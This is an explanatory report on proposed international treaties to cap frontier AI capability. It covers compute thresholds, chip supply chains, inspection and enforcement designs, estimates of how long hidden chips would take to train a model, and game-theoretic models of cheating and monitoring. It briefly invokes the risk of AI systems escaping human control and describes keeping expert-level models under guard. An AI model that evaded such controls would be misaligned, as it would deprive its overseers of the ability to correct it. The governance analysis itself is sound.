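# International limits on frontier AI development: what would keep capability below a threshold for everyone

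## What it would take for no one to build more capable AI

An international limit on frontier AI development would be an agreement among states to keep every AI system in the world below a chosen level of ability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. No such agreement exists, but several research groups have drafted one, most of them because they worry that much stronger systems could escape human control. The drafts all rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and that the chips that supply it are expensive and come from very few factories. States could therefore count the chips, monitor their use, and forbid the largest training runs along with some kinds of research.

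The rules, monitoring and penalties of such an agreement make up a restriction regime, and its capability threshold is the level of ability that no system may exceed. The regime succeeds if it achieves sustained non-development, meaning that no actor anywhere builds AI above the threshold for as long as the regime's members intend. People disagree about whether that would be good, and this disagreement also affects how long the regime lasts, because a government that expects to lose more than it gains from a limit will stay out or leave.

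### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros), according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

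In post-training, developers then refine the model by training it further on examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. After that, people use the model, a stage called inference, and every answer requires more computation.

For a decade, most progress came from bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, as models work through intermediate steps before answering. It also describes the spread of distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation cannot by itself push past the best existing model, but it can pass on abilities with little data. Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. These trends are a problem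 for a regime whose main rule is a cap on large training runs.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish training AI models from running them, because the same chips do both. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### The chips and the few firms behind them

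AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts usually measure their computing speed in H100-equivalents. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, can perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that five leading American developers each had between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute.

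Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips but do not make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all the leading designs. Its most advanced plants depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and costly and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix leads, and Samsung's share of HBM revenue reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026 (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

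Memory and packaging suit a regime better than logic because limits on them would fall almost wholly on AI, while limits on logic plants would also affect phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic, the processor part. Memory was the scarcest input that year, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

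China is a partial exception because Huawei makes its Ascend chips, which were roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, through a separate supply chain. That chain is limited by lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese toolmakers are aiming to make about five of the older deep-ultraviolet machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that their extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) prototype has produced no chips. In October 2026 China was advertising a breakthrough in EUV, though Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was doubtful. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history to anchor their forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV in the late 2030s. State funding and the chance to copy a known design could bring the date forward. A regime that depends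 on the present supply chain can therefore rely on it for perhaps a decade, which is less time than some of the drafts call for.

### Why rules count operations

Governments care about what an AI system can do, and the amount of arithmetic used to train it is only a proxy for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) states a preference for limiting capability directly. But no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the aim is to prevent the model from existing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that tests look only for dangers someone has already thought of. A developer can, however, estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in advance from the number of chips, their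 speed and the length of the run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators worry about and what they can measure.

The drafts limit both the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, and the speed of any unmonitored group of chips, measured in FLOP per second. The first limit defines which training runs are forbidden, and the second makes a forbidden run too slow to finish in secret.

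Existing law uses compute thresholds only to trigger scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. These rules rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They also impose no duties based on the compute used to run a model, so *Beyond Training* (2026) treats training thresholds as only a useful first screen.

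Under a long-lived ban, a fixed compute threshold would let capability rise, because as methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model. The compute threshold therefore has to come down to keep capability below a fixed level. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than its predecessors needed. But every reduction brings more chips and chip owners under the rules.

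### The claim under examination

The claim that no one will build more capable AI means that no actor crosses the capability threshold over a period of years. It is false if even one actor crosses it at any point in that period. Three better-known policies require much less.

Slowing the leaders only delays more capable AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to expect somewhat longer delays. Followers learn partly from the leader and have less to learn as they get closer, so in his illustrative model a rival six months behind still catches up with a leader that has stopped, but takes 12 months to do so.

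Licensing lets AI capability rise under supervision. A government that requires safety tests before a large training run still expects the run to happen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accordingly treats national rules tied to compute and an international non-proliferation regime as separate institutions.

A state that denies chips to a rival protects its own lead and keeps building more capable AI. Evidence from export controls can therefore show how well states keep hardware from others, but not whether they would accept limits on their own.

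Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposed limits would eventually end, because a broad restriction also gives up AI's benefits. Their proposed lengths vary widely. One plan that Gan examines would pause development for five years, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, until researchers can make much stronger AI safely.

### Five conditions

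Sustained non-development requires all of the following.

1. Access: actors who might cross the threshold cannot obtain enough chips, chip-making equipment, cloud computing or model weights to do it.
2. Substitution: better algorithms, other hardware, distillation and extra computation at use do not reduce the need for controlled inputs faster than the controls tighten.
3. Detection: other parties discover a breakout, meaning a secret or open advance past the limit, while they still have time to act.
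4. Response: those parties are able to stop a breakout, and a would-be violator believes that they will.
5. Participation: every state that matters prefers staying in to racing.

Existing analyses each cover part of this list. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to break the agreement must be under control. They divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, which covers access and detection but deliberately leaves out politics. Gan models detection, response and participation, and takes as given how much each country values winning. Proposals to restrict research address substitution, since chip controls do not restrict better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from this gap.

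Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. If a violator has few chips, its project takes longer and inspectors have more time to find it. But stopping a violator always requires both detection and a government willing to act on it. If a state with its own chip industry stays out, limits on access to chips fail for that state and for anyone it supplies. Substitution weakens the most conditions, because when a forbidden model needs fewer chips, more actors already own enough of them and the building that houses them is harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Closer monitoring can compensate for a while, but members have to pay for it and tolerate the intrusion, which makes them less willing to participate.

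The conditions also have to hold at all times. Gan shows how an agreement can weaken even while everyone complies. Countries keep installing chips during a pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and needs less time to reach the frontier where development stopped. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years. The inputs are assumptions, not measurements of any country, but catch-up time would also fall with other inputs as long as usable compute keeps growing. The response window, the time others have before a breakout becomes decisive, shrinks as catch-up time falls. A lapse is also hard to undo because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so even a brief lapse can end non-development while the treaty remains in force.

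### Chips and time: a worked example

Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If each H100 delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days and 16 chips would take about five years.

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year for three years. Scher and colleagues cite threefold a year as the historical rate.

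| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes |
| 1,743,000 (OpenAI's use, end of 2025) | 24 minutes | under 1 minute |

The larger clusters would lose some time to coordination, so their figures are lower bounds. Even so, a party that took over its own declared data centres would need only hours, so the defence has to be the ability to shut them down quickly.

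Five years is a high estimate for the small cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. A training run that long normally makes little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. Epoch AI uses these trends in hardware and methods to estimate the longest run worth doing. If a regime froze hardware and research, developers would no longer have this reason to avoid long runs.

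Many organisations could afford a thousand chips, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times as much as a thousand chips provide.

### Yearly risk over 20 years: a worked example

If a regime has the same chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, *p* must be about 0.5%, or one failure in 190 years. The chance of lasting 20 years falls to 82% if the yearly risk is 1%, and to 36% if it is 5%.

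The five conditions share that half a percent. If their failures were independent and equally likely, each could fail only about once in a thousand years. If each instead had a 1% yearly risk of failing, which would be an excellent record for most institutions, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting 20 years. Real failures would probably cluster, since one algorithmic advance could defeat access and detection together. For the same individual risks, clustering improves the regime's odds somewhat, because the failures overlap.

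Assuming a constant yearly risk of failure is optimistic, because the risk could rise as chips accumulate and methods improve. If a regime's risk started at 0.1% a year and doubled every three years, then for its first six years the regime would look safer than the 90% standard requires, but its chance of lasting all 20 years would be about 67%.

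## What the proposed agreements would forbid

Each published design is a hypothesis about which prohibitions would satisfy the five conditions. The most complete is the treaty text by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2025 they believed their fifteen articles would be technically sufficient if states adopted them at once, but they warned that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that governments did not yet have the will to sign it.

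### A ban in fifteen articles

Under the draft, a developer may carry out any training run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Before a larger run, it must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

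By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but caps further training of them at 10²³ FLOP.

States would have 120 days to find every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but under inspection. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Members could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would slow the build-up of chips. In Gan's model, that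 build-up shortens a violator's path to the frontier.

To slow the development of workarounds, the draft also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. If the treaty's technical body bans a line of research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it either. Scher and colleagues regret this provision but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that might come with little warning.

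The agreement has no end date. Members might lift the halt once research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a record of several years' success.

### Who decides, and who may use force

An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either government can therefore block the threshold reductions that would keep capability from gradually rising.

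The same consensus rule weakens inspections. A party that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection, which gives the host 24 hours to open the site. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. If a founding member did this, the others would have to rely on their intelligence services and on the right of any party to act alone.

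Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It has to publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. The other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters spell out these threats, which similar treaties usually leave unspoken, because they think a violator is easier to deter when it knows what will follow.

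By default, members would not sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to states that stay out. Those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could withdraw that access too. Sales of chipmaking equipment to members would also need the council's consent, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms treaties. During that period it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and Article XII still applies to it afterwards. The drafters found no real precedent for these terms, and a government that had decided to race ahead on AI would have little reason to obey them. They therefore mention physical alternatives, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently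 shut off each other's clusters.

### A higher cap and a moving ceiling

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. It also caps the speed at which a system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined rated speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap limits the extra computation a system can use when it runs, which a training cap misses. Aguirre counts the computation that went into a teacher model toward the total for any model distilled from it, so a developer could not get under the training cap by distilling a model that exceeds it.

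Enforcement would start in the United States. The government would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop runs above the cap. It would also warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Chipmakers would then add a control to their hardware so that any fast-linked cluster of about 1,000 H100s or more needed regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. Later, an international agency would take over the limits and could lower them as algorithms improved.

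Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AI unless the cap is quite low. Below the cap, the plan relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, but thinks it would take even more political will. *A Narrow Path* would route all frontier development through a single international body and use outright prohibitions instead of graduated rules.

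The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, would limit capability directly and for a shorter time. In its scenario *AI 2040* (2026), which it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's "Plan A" begins with a pause on all new training while each country declares its computing infrastructure, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the later steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments move nearly all chips into data centres that each can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put those models to work on alignment,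 locked inside guarded data centres.

Plan A slows research on algorithms but does not make it secret. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that someone would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and called for penalties for sharing such work. A defender of the plan warned that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant asked what would keep both governments in the deal if they knew of such a method and each could run it undetected. The first reader answered that secrecy would mainly buy time.

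AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that use neither a FLOP cap nor a ceiling. Governments could make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to bar companies from using an AI model in their own research until nine months after they finish training it. The group wrote these rules for the United States but considers them promising internationally. The rules would slow development without stopping it, unless the share for customers rose to 100%.

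### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

| Proposal | Forbidden | Oversight of training starts at | Largest cluster outside close monitoring | Intended length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of old models above 10²³ | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | No end date; possibly decades |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100-equivalents | Until members agree to lift it |
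| AI Futures Project | Models above an agreed ceiling of ability | All training | None, in principle | Until about 2040 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would keep lowering its threshold, so any number in their design is only a starting point.

The two fixed caps reflect different guesses about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They set their cap slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre set a cap higher than the compute used to train any model by then. Even Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates, used half that amount.

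The higher cap makes participation easier, because no company has to give up a scale of training it has already reached. It also makes detection easier, because inspectors can ignore clusters of a few hundred chips. But it depends more on substitution staying slow. At 40% of rated speed, a cluster just below Aguirre's line of 1,000 chips performs about 1.3×10²⁵ operations a year, 79 times less than the cap. After four years of progress at the historical rate of threefold a year, that cluster could train a model in a year that matches today's 10²⁷ FLOP model. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored would need almost eight years of progress to do the same.

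A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion was more hopeful about leaving algorithms unrestricted, and guessed that tight limits on compute alone might gain 15 to 30 years. That estimate assumes that researchers short of chips would discover better methods more slowly, so the threefold rate would not continue.

The proposals differ on how well hardware can control access. Aguirre believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version of remote permission. Withholding that permission would also be a quick way to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around such controls on current chips. They cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so they want inspectors on site from the start.

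The lower cap does nothing about models that already exist. The drafters judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance AI research by themselves, but Alexander dates "the rise and quick takeover of coding agents", programs that write software with little supervision, to early 2026. By the drafters' reasoning, once a model can automate much of AI development, a regime has to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors would then have to judge what each data centre's models are working on, which is harder than checking that no one is training models.

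### The dispute over seeking a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry money, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

The lost benefits could be very large, since stronger AI might speed up medicine and economic growth. Aguirre argues that much of this does not require general systems above human level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Aguirre grants that cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that people can still build stronger AI after waiting, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster.

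Alexander points out that a long enough delay would add more risk than it removed, because AI might prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If these other dangers carry a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe comparable to extinction, and stronger AI would have averted any such catastrophe, a 20-year halt would add about four percentage points of risk. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, the halt would be worthwhile if it removed more than two-fifths of that danger. For someone who puts the chance at 1%, the halt would add more risk than it could remove.

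Plan A tries to avoid the trade-off by allowing AI up to the level of the best human experts, and in its scenario the economy grows by more than 100% in some years. Scher and colleagues would stop well short of that. They doubt anyone could be confident of aligning such systems or of getting useful work from them under guard, and they fear the systems would speed up progress toward superintelligence. Both groups consider superintelligence dangerous, but they disagree about whether AI just below that level would help with the problem or bring it closer.

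A second objection is that a halt would concentrate power in governments, which would track researchers, gather chips into known places and approve training runs. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards. Their response is less convincing about states than about companies, because the council they propose would give two governments a veto over everyone else's rules, while other countries could only recommend amendments. Aguirre would limit oversight to reports of how much computing a cluster does, without access to data or models, but admits that the scheme resembles nationalising computing.

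A blunt rule such as a compute limit has the advantage of applying to every company equally. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors limit each company's risk, but it warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

The third objection is that a halt would be unlikely to last. Plan A's designers expect a permanent pause, which they call Plan S, to collapse within years or decades, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the race might then resume in worse political conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might fail, but say that leaders can always shorten a long halt, whereas a five-year pause might end before anyone has solved alignment. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all AI chips, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the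 industry. They decided against it because they thought strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough, and because existing AI is useful.

Whether hidden chips would defeat an agreement depends on what counts as failure. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Alexander, that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Epoch AI's figures, the five leading American developers alone had at least 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1.5% of those stayed hidden, the remaining 45,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 15 hours and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in under two years. Plan A could survive such a run as long as it gave nobody a decisive lead, but under either fixed cap the run would end sustained non-development.

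Other critics would focus on helping society withstand AI. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Scher and colleagues support such work but think it would come too late for some threats. Biological weapons may remain cheaper to use than to defend against, and AI able to attack computer networks may arrive before anyone has secured them. Scher and colleagues' reply is strongest for dangers that could do irreversible harm before defences catch up. Where AI's effects spread as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, societies would have more time to adapt and governments would have less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

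## Formal models of an agreement between two rivals

A government will keep to an agreed halt only while it prefers that to racing, and its preference depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists, who study such decisions mathematically, assign each side a numerical payoff for every outcome and then look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no party can gain by changing only its own conduct. Most models of AI restraint have two players because few states have the chips and researchers to compete for the lead. These models leave out the added difficulties of a coalition of many states.

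### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, offer a model simple enough to work by hand. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 1 to each of them. If one side breaks it, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and the two race. The race may end in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both, and losing the race is also worth 0. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if

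value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 2, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, the race carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the side that defects first wins 60% of the races that end safely. Defecting first is then worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement. If the first to defect wins 80% of the races that end safely, defecting first is worth 1.12 and the agreement fails. The threshold is about 71%.

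The two cases differ only in the cheater's head start, which depends on how soon the other side notices. If the other side notices immediately, the cheater's chance of winning stays near one half. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements that rely on verification to be more stable, on the whole, than chips that enforce the rules automatically. A state that got around automatic rules would be racing a rival whose chips were still locked.

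In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the agreement holds unless the first to defect has at least a 74% chance of winning. The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put winning anywhere from 2 to 10. The chance of winning needed to make defection worthwhile falls to 56% at a value of 2 and to about 11% at a value of 10.

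The inequality also gives the level of danger above which racing never pays. If the first to defect is certain to win, the last factor is 1, and cooperation holds only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/(value of winning). That threshold is 33% when winning is worth 1.5, 50% when it is worth 2 and 75% when it is worth 4. Aarne and Petrie instead give the threshold as 1/(value of winning), which agrees with their inequality only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 4, their formula makes the agreement stable at any risk above 25%. But at a 30% risk and with even odds of winning, cheating is worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is above 1, so it pays. A bigger prize raises the danger needed to deter racing, whereas their formula lowers it. Their main example uses the inequality itself, so this error does not affect it.

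A more doubtful assumption is that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. In the first example above, where cheating was worth 0.84, a state would do better by cheating once losing was worth more than 0.57.

### Whether a shared danger deters anyone

In that model, a more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same when one state is ahead of the other. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe would far exceed the benefit of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be smaller and the states are almost level, both race, because a small gain in speed could decide the outcome.

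Between these extremes, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to, so the result depends on trust. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the threat of a worse disaster does not deter deployment. It models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy its system. A disaster would harm both sides whoever caused it, so that harm does not affect a state's choice between going first and going second. In a simplified version, the race ends in disaster with probability *p*, and a disaster lowers each side's payoff by *D*. The winner expects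 (1 − *p*) × prize − *pD* and the loser expects −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*) × prize, however large *D* is. Tan calls the conditions in which both sides deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

The models disagree about what a state achieves by holding back. In the first two, a mutual pause removes the danger, so each state has something to lose by ending it. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and waiting makes nobody safer. Tan draws the same contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help keep a halt in place but do little to restore one that has collapsed. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing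 the winner's prize, so that developers have less to lose by coming second.

### How a follower catches up

These models take the cheater's advantage as given. Gan derives it from the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If *a* is the speed of own research, *δ* the share that diffusion closes and *G* the gap when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

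ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*.

This version assumes constant research speed. The full model also lets research accelerate as compute grows and as AI helps with the work. Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculates the diffusion needed to match them. Diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

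The six-month lead is close to the finding of a 2026 Epoch AI analysis, cited by Finke, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The share that comes from diffusion is much less certain because nobody has measured it directly. That share matters a great deal, since a follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months instead of 12.

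Catch-up time falls during a mutual pause, even though the gap stays the same, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Diffusion does not speed up with compute, so the catch-up time falls by less than half in the first year, from 12 months to 8.61 months. The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, which Gan sets to zero in the main example.

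The level at which development stops also affects the window. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing models help researchers build their successors, so a violator starting from a higher cap would cover the remaining distance to dangerous AI faster. Gan similarly assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with AI that can only automate machine-learning engineering. A low cap such as the one Scher and colleagues propose would give other states more time to respond.

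### Temptation and the cost of watching

The second half of Gan's model is a game between the two countries, with the same payoffs for each.

| A country's own payoff | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In one model, two countries each choose whether to advance AI development or pause it. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

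Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both advance and receive a payoff of 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can change the result, because a country that detects a breakout in time can restart its own programme and reduce the violator's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

Gan assumes that a breakout comes to light at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that nobody finds it within a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). A country will comply if

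3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The monitoring rate must therefore be at least 0.383 divided by the window. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a violator in time.

A country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed cost of 27 per unit of *m*, this pays for at most 0.056 findings a month, which is just enough to deter a breakout when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

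A 32% chance of detection deters cheating only if governments weigh the odds exactly as they do in the model. A government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the risk or cared more about winning, would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take ln(10)/12 = 0.192 findings a month at the start of the pause, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. A single success would end sustained non-development, so a regime with that aim would need far more monitoring than it takes to make cheating not worth the risk.

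### How long cooperation lasts

Gan finds that a voluntary agreement is possible for the first 18.9 months of a pause, by which point the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. At month 18, each country still receives a payoff of 1.044 after paying for monitoring, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By month 24, it would receive 0.699. Enough monitoring to deter a breakout would still be technically possible, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

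| Change from the main example | Shortest catch-up time that works | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | At least month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |
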